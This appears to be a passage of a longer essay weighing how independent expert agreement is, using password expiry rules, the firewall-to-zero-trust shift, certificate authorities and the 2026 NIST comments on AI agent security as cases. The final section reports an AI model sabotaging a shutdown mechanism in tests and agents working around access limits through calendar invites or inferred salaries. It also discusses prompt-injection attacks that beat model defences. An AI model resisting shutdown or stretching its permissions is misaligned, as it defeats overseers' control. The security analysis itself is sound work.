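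The median required password strength was 19.9 bits for .com sites, 31.0 for banks and brokerages, 43.7 for universities and 47.6 for government sites. Security needs do not seem to explain these differences, because the largest and most attacked sites did not have the strictest rules. Facebook, with 400 million users, accepted passwords of six digits, while Ohio State University, with about 52,000 students, required 41.4 bits. PayPal required only 26.6 bits, although it was the most common target of phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. The brokerage Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion and also accepted six digits.

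Whether a site had to compete for users was a much better predictor.

| Feature of the site | Median strictness with it | Median strictness without it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries advertising | 19.9 bits | 41.4 bits |
| Users can choose another site when they sign up | 19.9 bits | 41.5 bits |
| Pays for search advertising (busiest sites left out) | 28.8 bits | 41.4 bits |

Florêncio and Herley explain this by whether an organisation loses money when its password rules inconvenience users. An online shop loses a sale when a customer forgets her password, but a university does not lose a student. Security staff nearly everywhere ask for stricter rules, but their colleagues object only at organisations where those rules lose money. Forced expiry fits the same pattern, since every site in the sample that clearly required it belonged to a university or a government agency. The intervals ranged from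 60 days to 18 months.

US banks generally have to refund customers for fraudulent electronic transfers, yet their password rules were more lenient than those of most universities. This is evidence against the explanation that commercial sites were lax because their users bore the losses from break-ins, although that explanation is plausible for free email. Universities and agencies might have needed stronger passwords if they were worse at protecting their files of password hashes. Florêncio and Herley accept that strict rules help after such a file is stolen, but point out that the organisation is then making its users compensate for its own weakness.

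They also concede that universities and agencies may have been under more pressure to follow the NIST and Defense Department guidelines. With only 75 sites, it is hard to separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of a lack of competition. The University of Phoenix, a commercial university that advertises for students, required 36.2 bits, less than the median of 44.5 for large universities, which suggests that competition mattered. The government's recruitment site USAJobs required 52.7 even though people are free not to use it, which fits the explanation based on guidelines better. Under either explanation, these organisations would probably have adopted strict rules whether or not the rules improved security.

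Organisations could not easily learn from experience whether their password rules worked. An organisation with strict rules and no break-ins cannot tell whether looser rules would have worked just as well. After a break-in, it often can't tell whether the attacker guessed a password or tricked the user into revealing it, and if it stored passwords properly, as hashes, it can't see whether the victims' passwords were weak. RockYou, a maker of social media applications, tightened its password rules after an attacker used SQL injection to steal 32 million passwords. The company had stored them in plain text, so long, complicated passwords were as exposed as simple ones.

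### Predicting the next password

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter directly tested whether password expiry shuts out someone who knows an old password. They knew of no earlier measurement, although organisations had used expiry for 25 years. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where they worked, made users change passwords every three months and include a letter, a digit and a symbol. The university gave them 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, without the users' names.

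They recovered as many passwords as they could with ordinary cracking tools. This left 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to attack. They then wrote a program that makes small edits to the old password, such as raising a digit by one, capitalising a letter or moving the symbols to the front. The program learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits to try first, and they tested it on the remaining fifth. The most successful single edit replaced a 1 with a 2.

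With up to three edits in a row, the program found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. This figure applies to an attacker who has the new hash and can test guesses on his own computer. An attacker guessing on the login page gets only a few attempts before the system locks him out. For that case, a list of 50 single edits contained the right one for 17% of accounts, and the program needed fewer than five guesses on average to reach it. Users who had made such edits before tended to do so again, and with up to three edits the program found 63% of their later passwords.

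The sample somewhat overstates the attacker's chances because it leaves out about 2,600 accounts, mostly ones whose passwords were not cracked. Even if the program had failed on all of them, its success rate would have been about 31%. A thief who uses phishing can also get strong passwords.

### What expiry could still do

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter quote the best defence of password expiry, which S. Alexander, a system administrator, published in 2006. He granted that expiry is useless against an attacker who does all his damage at once. But an attacker who wants to keep reading someone's mail for months has to do extra work after each change. If passwords last 90 days, one stolen at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average. The three researchers call this reasoning sound in general terms, and their own figures do not fully refute it, since their program failed to find 59%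 of the later passwords.

So expiry helps only if nobody notices the theft, the thief wants to come back, and he can neither predict the next password nor set up another way in beforehand. It inconveniences all users several times a year, and some respond by choosing simpler passwords. Zhang and his co-authors could not measure that last effect, because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. The case for expiry is much stronger when a computer generates each new password at random, as Brand and Makey intended.

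### The reversal

People had objected to such rules before 2017. Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful* warns that expiry can make matters worse, since people who forget a new password lose access to their work. But by 2017 researchers had the data that Burr had asked for in vain, because thieves had published hundreds of millions of real passwords. *Testing metrics for password creation policies* (Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2010) tested Burr's method of estimating password strength on leaked passwords, including one set of more than 32 million. Such collections showed that people forced to use symbols and digits keep arriving at the same few tricks. Herley told McMillan, "It's not really random if you and 10,000 other people are doing it."

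British government guidance moved away from the old rules in 2015, and NIST's rewrite of June 2017 largely followed the same lines, according to the University College London security blog Bentham's Gaze. Paul Grassi, who led the rewrite, had expected a light edit, but his group started from scratch. Burr, by then retired, told McMillan, "Much of what I did I now regret." Grassi thought he was being too hard on himself, because the document had "held up for 10 to 15 years". It did stay in use that long, but organisations would probably have kept it just as long if its rules did nothing for security.

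In the 2017 text, NIST said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes, which in its terminology discourages the practice without forbidding it. The next revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, according to NIST. The final version, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), uses "SHALL NOT", which allows no exceptions for anyone who claims to follow the guidelines. It prohibits composition rules in the same terms. A system must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. It must also reject common or leaked passwords and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

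Some websites still require a new password every month or two. As more of them drop the requirement, the new rules will also come to look like a consensus, even though many organisations will have adopted them only because NIST did. The measurements from North Carolina and the leaked passwords are evidence for the change. If another thousand organisations copied clause 6 of NIST's new text, they would add almost nothing to that evidence. An organisation that compared its account break-ins before and after it stopped requiring regular password changes would add more, whatever it found.

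## The network perimeter and the move to zero trust

Organisations kept forced password expiry for decades with almost no evidence that it worked. In the same years they agreed, with good reason, that their main security boundary was a firewall around the internal network. A firewall is a machine or program that controls which traffic may pass between two networks. Under this perimeter model, computers inside the firewall trust one another, and anything outside may be hostile. Engineers later came to agree on a nearly opposite principle, zero trust, under which a request is not trusted any more for coming from inside. Some writers in 2026 cite this change as a precedent for the agreement on AI agents. They also cite the history of certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites.

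### Why firewalls made sense

In November 1988 the Internet worm, a self-copying program, spread through thousands of computers. Around that time, staff at AT&T's Bell Labs scanned 1,300 of their own machines and found that more than 300 had at least one known security hole. Cheswick (1990) reports this count in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* and explains that people often installed an operating system and then forgot about it. Repairing every machine meant following up with hundreds of owners, but a few specialists could look after one well-guarded gateway.

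AT&T's gateway kept the worm out because it ran neither of the two programs the worm attacked. Cheswick admits that luck also helped. The company had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the few machines configured to use it shut down before the worm could cross.

*A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992), from another company, Digital Equipment Corporation, called it "not acceptable" to connect a private corporate network to the internet without such a gateway. Anyone could check the reasoning behind this agreement. Strangers were breaking in through bugs in network programs, and a firewall stops a stranger's traffic from reaching the bug. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) counted 13 security warnings issued in 1998 by CERT, an American centre that tracks software flaws. Nine concerned buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory.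 Encryption and passwords do not prevent such attacks, but a firewall shields most of the vulnerable programs.

Bellovin also stated the model's assumption that everyone on one side of the firewall is trustworthy and anyone on the other side may be an enemy. In practice, staff and their computers had to be inside, attackers had to be outside, and traffic had to pass through a few guarded points.

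The model also works better for small networks. Suppose each computer inside has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in by a route that avoids the firewall, such as an infected disk, and that these chances are independent. In an office with 50 computers, the probability that at least one lets an attacker in is about 5% a year. With 1,300 computers it is 73%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. Once inside, the attacker has the same access as everyone else.

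### Warnings from firewall designers

Cheswick described his old gateway's protection as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", because it left the machines behind it untested. His team kept scanning those machines for security holes, and he warned that insiders could bring in infected programs.

Other engineers had similar doubts. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history based on documents and interviews, quotes the report of a 1994 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical development. The report records the concern that firewalls create a false sense of security and so lead to lax security behind them. It also describes firewalls as more a reaction to the difficulty of configuring many computers safely than a solution to a security problem.

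By 1999 Bellovin, who had written a standard book on firewalls with Cheswick, thought the central assumption was in question because business partners needed to reach systems inside the network and employees were connecting from home. He proposed that administrators write one central policy and have every computer enforce it, identifying other machines by cryptographic certificates instead of their place in the network. An ordinary office machine would then accept mail only from the company's mail gateway, so an attacker who controlled another office machine could no longer connect to it and exploit a bug in its mail program.

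He did not want to abolish firewalls, and argued that they still protected old or faulty software. In *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, including Bellovin, wrote that the traditional model had "worked well" for small and medium-sized networks but that telecommuting and faster, more numerous connections threatened to make it obsolete.

### From the Jericho Forum to a federal standard

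In 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs, mostly in Britain, founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against reliance on the perimeter. They worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP and the chemical company ICI. One of them, Paul Simmonds, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. Oil companies also had to exchange data with survey firms and have employees work on other companies' premises.

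The Jericho Forum called the change "de-perimeterisation". In its 2007 commandments, it accepted that firewalls might still give basic protection, but said that individual systems and data would have to protect themselves. When the group closed in October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on its behalf that de-perimeterisation was an established "fact" that the whole industry understood. But in December 2014, Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp* that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce a perimeter.

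John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave the idea its lasting name. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) told security staff to treat all network traffic as untrusted, give each user the least access they need, and inspect and log everything. Its main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker who sold criminals access to credit reports. They stole about 30,000 identities and continued for two years after he left his job. The case shows that trusting insiders is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for Kindervag's remedy. The criminals had valid passwords, so checking every request would have stopped them only if someone had cancelled the passwords or the system had also checked the device.

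In late 2009, attackers whom officials later linked to the Chinese government broke into Google and at least 20 other organisations, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google then built BeyondCorp, a system that lets employees work from any network and has no privileged internal network. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, presents BeyondCorp as a response to Aurora. Google (2019) gives broader reasons, including staff who worked from home, contractors who needed only a few systems, and business software that had moved to other companies' servers.

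NIST, whose password rules had spread so widely, also published its own account of zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of ideas for making precise access decisions on each request, assuming that an attacker is already inside the network. In 2021, President Biden gave federal agency heads 60 days to plan for it.

### A check on every request

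Ward and Beyer describe what happens when a Google engineer opens the company's tool for reviewing code:

1. Her laptop sends the request to an access proxy, a server on the public internet that stands in front of the tool, along with a certificate that identifies the laptop.
2. If the proxy does not recognise her, it sends her to a login page, where she proves her identity with a password and a second factor. She returns with a temporary token.
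3. A program checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop and has it in good order, and that both have a high enough trust level. A laptop without recent security updates may have a lower one.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request on. Otherwise it refuses.

The program repeats its checks on every later request, and the checks are the same whether the user is in a coffee shop or at Google's headquarters. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines whether they may have what they requested. A perimeter system can do both when the user enters the network and then not check again.

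| Who sends the request | Typical perimeter model | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in the office | Gets in because of her location | Gets in if she and her device pass the checks |
| The same employee in a hotel | Needs a private connection into the internal network | Gets in if she and her device pass the same checks |
| An attacker who controls an office printer | Can reach many internal systems | Fails the checks on user and device |
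| An attacker who controls an employee's laptop while she is logged in | Can reach many internal systems | Can reach what she can reach, until a check detects the problem |

Zero trust therefore limits the damage from a break-in without ruling one out, and it still requires some trust. Rose and colleagues compare the perimeter model to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can move around the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, but a small area of trust always remains behind it. The system also has to trust the databases of users and devices, and Google warns that errors in them lead to wrong decisions about access.

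People who endorse zero trust do not all mean the same design. Kindervag emphasised inspecting traffic inside the network, while Google concentrated on users and devices. Google checks every request, but one principle in the NIST document requires a decision only for each session, and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". By Miller's condition of social calibration, these endorsements support the general principle more than any one design.

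### How separately people reached zero trust

Several of the best-known endorsements come from a single line of influence. Kindervag credits the Jericho Forum in an endnote, and Rose and colleagues credit both the Forum and Kindervag. Forrester had also presented its model directly to NIST, in a document that repeats Kindervag's remark about an "old saying" among security staff: "We want our network to be like an M&M", hard outside and soft inside.

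Spencer and Pizio point out that Cheswick had used that saying to criticise a weakness, and Kindervag turned it into something engineers had wanted. Walker also describes the old security as crunchy outside and chewy in the middle. The shared phrase makes it likely that their ideas passed through some of the same talks and articles, though it does not prove that one writer copied another. The principles behind zero trust, least privilege and checking every access, go back further, to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper.

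The US Department of Defense is a better candidate for a separate discovery. Its Black Core design used end-to-end encryption to protect information on networks that extended into hostile territory. Spencer and Pizio think it may have been an independent version of the same idea, though they also say it may only have helped lead to the Forum's version.

Google's independence is harder to judge. Ward and Beyer cite no earlier work, but engineers can be influenced by an idea without citing it, and both the Forum's campaign and Kindervag's report were public before 2011. Walker's statement that BeyondCorp "pioneered the concept of zero trust" is hard to reconcile with those dates.

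Aurora also targeted Akamai, a company that delivers web content. The attackers took over an administrator's account that could log in to any of its systems. In *9 Years After*, Ellis (2019), then its head of security, writes that Akamai "followed a parallel path" away from trust based on location. Both companies tried 802.1X, a standard for identifying devices when they join a network. Google made it part of BeyondCorp, while Ellis concluded that it was wrong for Akamai's corporate network. Akamai would probably not have made that decision if it were merely copying Google, which supports his account.

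Even if the two companies never spoke, they had learned from the same attack. Aurora was evidence that intruders could get past a perimeter and then move freely, and it would have pushed both companies to look for an alternative whether or not zero trust would work. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the perimeter was inadequate than that zero trust was effective.

Commercial interests also changed over time. The Jericho Forum's members were customers, who suffered when security products failed. Simmonds recalls telling suppliers, on behalf of thirty large organisations, "If you build it, we will buy it". Balaouras, who had also worked on Kindervag's 2010 report, says in *Zero Trust security*, written for Forrester, that vendors adapted their products and advertising to the model's popularity and that their hype caused confusion. IT Brew's *How John Kindervag got the last laugh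 on zero trust* (2025) describes Kindervag as chief evangelist at the security company Illumio. Google sells zero trust products through its cloud business.

The government's opinion was not fully independent either. According to NCCoE's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the 2020 document was developed with federal agencies and industry. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later NIST guide by Borchert, Howell and colleagues, has co-authors employed by Amazon, Broadcom and Cisco. These co-authors know how the products work, but their employers gain from a favourable conclusion. And after the presidential order, federal agencies had to plan for zero trust whatever they thought of it.

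### Whether zero trust reduces breaches

The best argument for zero trust is that an attacker who controls one device, such as a printer, can do less if every other system refuses that device's requests. Anyone can test this on a particular network. It is much harder to measure how many breaches the whole approach prevents, because few organisations adopt all of it, and those that do may also spend more on other security.

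Menard and Reyes examined ten years of breach reports collected by the telecommunications company Verizon and found that some aspects of zero trust were associated with more breaches and others with fewer. But they inferred a lack of zero trust from the breaches themselves, so we cannot tell from their data how often organisations that had adopted it stayed safe. Detection may also distort such figures. The credit bureaus in the Cummings case never noticed the thefts; a customer discovered them. An organisation that starts logging all its traffic, as Kindervag recommends, could detect more of its breaches and so record more of them even as the actual number fell.

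Other figures come from companies with products to sell. *Research shows the financial benefits of implementing zero trust* (Woollacott) reports on a study for Zscaler, a zero trust vendor. Scott Stransky of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, who led the study, points to the "large cost associated with the lack of zero trust". Organisations without zero trust may lack other protections too, so not all of that cost can be counted as a saving from adopting it. Microsoft (2022) advertised its products with a Forrester study that found a 92% return on investment over three years. Return on investment can include savings on software and staff time, so it does not measure breaches prevented. The measured benefits are much less certain than the industry's agreement suggests, although none of this is evidence against zero trust.

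### Certificate authorities and DigiNotar

Public-key encryption protects a visitor to a website only if the key belongs to that site. An eavesdropper who substitutes his own key can read everything. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks who controls a site and signs a certificate that links the site's name to its key. Browsers contain a list of trusted authorities. Under the original design, they accepted a certificate for any site from any authority on the list.

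Browser makers, banks, shops and governments all relied on this design. But unlike a majority vote among separately written programs, it failed if a single authority did, so adding even a trustworthy authority to a browser's list makes every site slightly less safe. If a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious compromise, the probability that at least one is compromised in a given year is 63%.

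In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that was valid for all of Google's main sites. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found signs that someone had used that certificate against about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had never been a DigiNotar customer and had no way to make it more secure.

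DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not announce it. The false Google certificate became public in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists, and the company went bankrupt in September.

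Engineers at Google, among them Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as an experimental internet standard in 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, normally a day. Chrome now rejects any public certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

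The logs are also designed so that their operators cannot quietly remove an entry. A log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any certificate changes that final fingerprint. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion by supplying only about 30 fingerprints.

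In 2015 Google's staff found in the Certificate Transparency logs that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Outsiders can use these logs to check what each authority has issued, so they no longer have to trust that every authority is reliable. The logs do not prevent such mistakes, however, and a false certificate may work until somebody notices it.

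### False claims and lapsed conditions

The agreement on firewalls failed in a different way from the agreement on certificate authorities. In the early 1990s it was largely true that a firewall would stop most attacks by strangers on a company whose staff and computers were all inside it. That remained true of such companies, but fewer companies fit that description as laptops, business partners and outside servers became part of ordinary work. The stronger claim, that machines inside a firewall should be trusted, was already false in 1988, as the scan at Bell Labs showed.

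The certificate authority system had a design weakness as soon as browsers trusted more than one authority. The weakness grew as browsers trusted more of them, but attackers could exploit it without any change in how people used the web. Anyone who believed that a valid certificate proved a site's identity was relying on every authority to be secure, which nobody had established.

The difference affects how much we can rely on an old agreement. Suppose independent engineers in 1992 made it 99% certain that a firewall was an adequate boundary under the conditions of the time. If there is only a 30% chance that a company still meets those conditions in 2010, and the firewall is inadequate without them, then the chance that it is adequate for that company is about 30%. A thousand more endorsements from 1992 could not raise that probability above 30%, because they contain no information about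 the company's network in 2010. The Jericho Forum's third commandment, "Assume context at your peril", similarly warns that a solution built for one environment may fail in another.

The conditions a perimeter depends on also stop holding at different times in different places. Global companies with thousands of partners were among the first to find the perimeter unworkable. Ward and Beyer wrote in 2014 that it still "works well enough" for companies whose employees all work in company buildings. So an engineer at an oil company and one at a small office could have disagreed about firewalls in 2005 and both been right about their own networks.

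## Who agrees about agent architecture, and how independently

Engineers who disagreed about firewalls could both be right, because they had different networks in mind. People who now agree that an AI agent's security comes from its architecture may likewise have different agents in mind, or be making different claims. Their views are unusually easy to compare because the US government asked for them in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the request on 8 January, with responses due by 9 March.

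### What NIST asked and who answered

The questions cover threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent, ways to limit and monitor its surroundings, and research needs. NIST asked respondents who were short of time to start with nine of them. In one of the nine, NIST asks which practices would improve security and suggests three kinds: controls in the model, controls in the system around it, and human oversight. In another, it asks how to constrain an agent's environment.

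Published counts of the answers range from "over 80" to 937. The highest figures, 932 and 937, are totals for the whole docket, and the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive also reported more than 930 when comments closed. A few late or duplicate comments could explain the difference of five. For example, *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026) is dated 11 March, two days after the deadline.

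The lower figures are for narrower categories of submission. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, counted over 500 "detailed" submissions. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted over 80 that they judged "substantive". Their list of links leaves out some long filings, including one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. None of these figures is the number of people who hold the industry view.

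NIST's own analysis is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-5). According to its abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

All three points closely match NIST's questions. NIST asked what threats are "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", how far such threats create barriers to adoption, and which existing guidelines are relevant and where they may not be appropriate. It had also limited the request to new risks that come from machine learning models. Someone who saw no new risks had little reason to respond, so the agreement that the threats are new is weak evidence that they are.

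The abstract doesn't list any agreement about where an agent's security boundary lies. Zenity's author, who used a language model tool to find common themes in the comments, reports "remarkable agreement" on what could go wrong but diverse opinions on how to fix it.

### Which claim the filings support

Wallsten and Lam report that prompt injection is the threat filers most often put first, and that filers consider model-level defences insufficient. They name four organisations that want at least one enforcement layer outside the model: the AI search company Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, and the software companies Elastic and CrowdStrike, which both sell security products.

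A sentence in Anthropic's filing (2026) comes closest to the architecture-only claim. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its requests to the tools) and the environment. It writes that what an agent can do when something goes wrong depends on the harness and the environment, not on the model.

But Anthropic's own examples count against the architecture-only claim. In one, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Neither case involves an attacker, and every permission check succeeds. A different model behind the same controls might have asked the user first, and then the difference in harm would come from the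 model. Anthropic therefore keeps model training as one of its layers and says that different layers catch different failures.

Perplexity takes a similar position. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe defences on the input and in the model, then a sandbox, then fixed rules for actions with serious consequences. They also explain why older controls may not be enough. Desktop computers give people broad access because most people mean well, fear punishment and act slowly. An agent acts at machine speed, so the same access is riskier.

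The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls for "combining deterministic controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Wallsten and Lam are right to count the Forum among supporters of an outside layer, but their summary leaves out the reasoning-based defenses that the Forum also recommends.

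Mallah (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *NIST RFI Response*, wants deterministic controls to come first, since such a control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". He also wants evaluators to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. That would be pointless if the model's dispositions were not part of its security.

Other filers agree that restrictions on a model's behaviour are not enough, but do not go on to call for outside controls on what an agent can reach. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that such restrictions cannot secure highly capable agents. It proposes reserving the most powerful hacking capabilities for users who can show that they are responsible, which limits who may use a model rather than what an agent can reach. Wallsten and Lam report that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,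 a research centre at Georgetown University, also rejects relying on the model to refuse harmful requests.

In the passages that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance that does not prescribe a single implementation. Those passages support none of the three readings.

A few filers argue against relying on architecture. CubeCommons' *Response to NIST/CAISI RFI* mainly argues that every agent has stretches between enforced checks when only the model's probabilistic behaviour governs what it does. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) warns that a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm that "no infrastructure control would prevent".

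| Filer | Kind of organisation | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | Outside-control claim, with controls scaled to what the agent can reach |
| Perplexity | Seller of agents | Outside-control claim, for actions with serious consequences |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body of model developers | Outside-control claim, with model-level defences also required |
| CrowdStrike and Elastic | Security vendors | Outside-control claim |
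| Future of Life Institute | Non-profit | Outside-control claim, with tests of the model as well |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | University research centre | Insufficiency claim |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | Insufficiency claim, with a different remedy |
| Two banking associations | Customers | None of the three |
| CubeCommons and The Box Commons | Dissenting filers | Against the architecture-only claim |

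No organisation in the table defends the architecture-only claim as a claim about harm, so the slogan that security lies in the architecture is stronger than what these organisations told the government. They agree most widely on the insufficiency claim and less widely on the outside-control claim.

### What the filers had already read

The filers had met Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege in many places, including the request itself. Before its first question, NIST mentions least privilege and zero trust as practices that organisations already apply to agents. Wallsten and Lam found that the controls filers recommended most often were least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. The most common position overall was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. To some extent, filers were repeating NIST's own documents.

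NIST's wording cannot explain all of the agreement, though. Its list of possible practices begins with controls in the model, so it gave respondents no reason to trust those controls less than the others.

Some filers also did more than repeat the principle. Li and colleagues argue that least privilege needs re-examination, because an agent decides its steps as it goes and nobody can fully predict which permissions it will need. By Goldman's inequality, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of filers who only cite the principle, because people who notice where an old rule fits badly would probably also notice if it did not fit at all.

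Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, is a more recent common source. He named prompt injection in 2022, and in 2025 he coined "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) recommends using the trifecta to judge an agent's risk, and discusses a rule that no agent should have all three abilities at once.

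Willison's ideas also reached others through the British government. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre took his rule about an agent's privileges from an exchange that included Willison. The Forum's March filing links to David C's post. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) cites the centre for the view that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, then cites a similar statement from OpenAI in December 2025. Counting Willison, the centre, the Forum and the foundation as four independent sources would count some of the same reasoning several times.

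The reasoning can still be good. Anyone can check, regardless of who first pointed it out, that an agent with no way to send data out cannot send a user's secrets to an attacker.

Some filers also relied on the same experimental evidence. According to Wallsten and Lam, both the Foundation for American Innovation and the Georgetown centre cite attacks that got past model-level defences more than 90% of the time. That figure matches the one in a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like Dietrich and List's jurors, these filers see the same evidence, so a flaw in the experiments would mislead every filer who relies on them.

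Some documents even share sentences. Anthropic's March filing and the Forum's June brief recommend the same five practices to companies that deploy agents, in the same order and almost the same words: sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, validation of inputs and outputs, and audit logs. Both also warn that an agent with corrupted memory can "carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely". The Forum discloses that it drew on discussions with its members' security experts, so the overlap is not improper, but the two documents are not separate assessments.

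A company can also be represented more than once, because it can file in its own name while several industry associations speak for it. Wallsten and Lam's list includes about a dozen such associations alongside individual companies. Greenstadt and colleagues, five of whom work at universities, wrote for an association of more than 270 research organisations, some of them industrial. Perplexity's filing has four authors, two of whom also belong to Purdue University. Mallah notes that many of his topics had already come up and won support in industry working groups he takes part in, including those of the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic gave that foundation the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

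### Who gains from the view

Many filers recommended something close to what they sell. Wallsten and Lam report that Okta, which manages logins for companies, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposes a domain-based naming service for agents. Elastic, whose software searches and monitors logs, proposes a system that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, calls identity infrastructure "a critical and underexamined dimension" of agent security.

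As in Holman and Bruner's model of drug research, everyone involved may be sincere. A company that believes in identity checks will build them and then recommend them. But it would probably recommend them whether or not they were the best defence, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A company with a commercial interest can still make good arguments. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants agents to run in virtual machines rather than containers, a lighter form of isolation. It points out that containers share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. That is true whatever Cognition sells, and an engineer can work out the consequences without trusting the company.

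Commercial interest cannot explain why organisations with nothing to sell, such as the Future of Life Institute, hold the same view. Mallah bases his recommendation partly on the worry that agents might pursue the wrong goals by themselves, as well as on the threat from attackers. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. This evidence is separate from the prompt injection experiments, so his support adds more than another security vendor's would. But his organisation campaigns about the dangers of AI, which gives it its own reasons to favour strict controls.

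Companies that would have to pay for outside controls were less enthusiastic. The banking associations opposed a single prescribed design, though not the controls themselves. BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NIST that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to govern with "rule-based security controls", and that an agent's switching between tools makes fixed policies hard to enforce, according to Cybersecurity Dive. BSA recommended recording what each agent may do and monitoring it in real time, which would help a company notice harm but might not prevent it.

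Model developers have a different interest. If an agent's environment determines how much damage it can do, whoever set up the environment bears much of the responsibility. A developer whose model had just leaked a customer's files would benefit from that division. The Forum's June brief divides the work this way. It assigns sandboxes, access limits and other deterministic controls to the companies that deploy agents, and it tells users that the potential damage from a failure grows with the permissions they have granted. It says developers have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection.

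Developers would sell more agents if customers believed that the model was safe by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both deny that it is, against their commercial interest, so their statements are good evidence that the model alone is not enough. Their statements are weaker evidence that controls are needed outside the model, because that claim moves work and blame to their customers. Anthropic's case is mixed, since it also sells finished agents and has to build outside controls for those itself.

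If responsibility does shift to the companies that deploy agents, their agreement should be more informative than the developers'. Wallsten and Lam report that Docusign, ServiceNow and Intuit all want human checks that become stricter as the stakes rise. Docusign gives the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. But Docusign sells software for signing contracts, so its example is weaker evidence than the same example from an ordinary customer would be.

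### A fragmented market

Wallsten and Lam think it unlikely for now that one group of companies could capture the process and have NIST write its preferences into a standard. The filers work at many layers, including models, identity, cloud computing, monitoring and sandboxes. Wallsten and Lam believe no layer is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the framework.

This is a reasonable argument about which control NIST will favour. An identity company and a sandbox company compete for the same security budget, and each has a reason to point out what the other's product misses. But both gain if customers conclude they need some control outside the model. Having many competing companies does not protect against an interest that nearly all of them share. In Miller's tobacco example, too, the studies varied but all had the same kind of sponsor.

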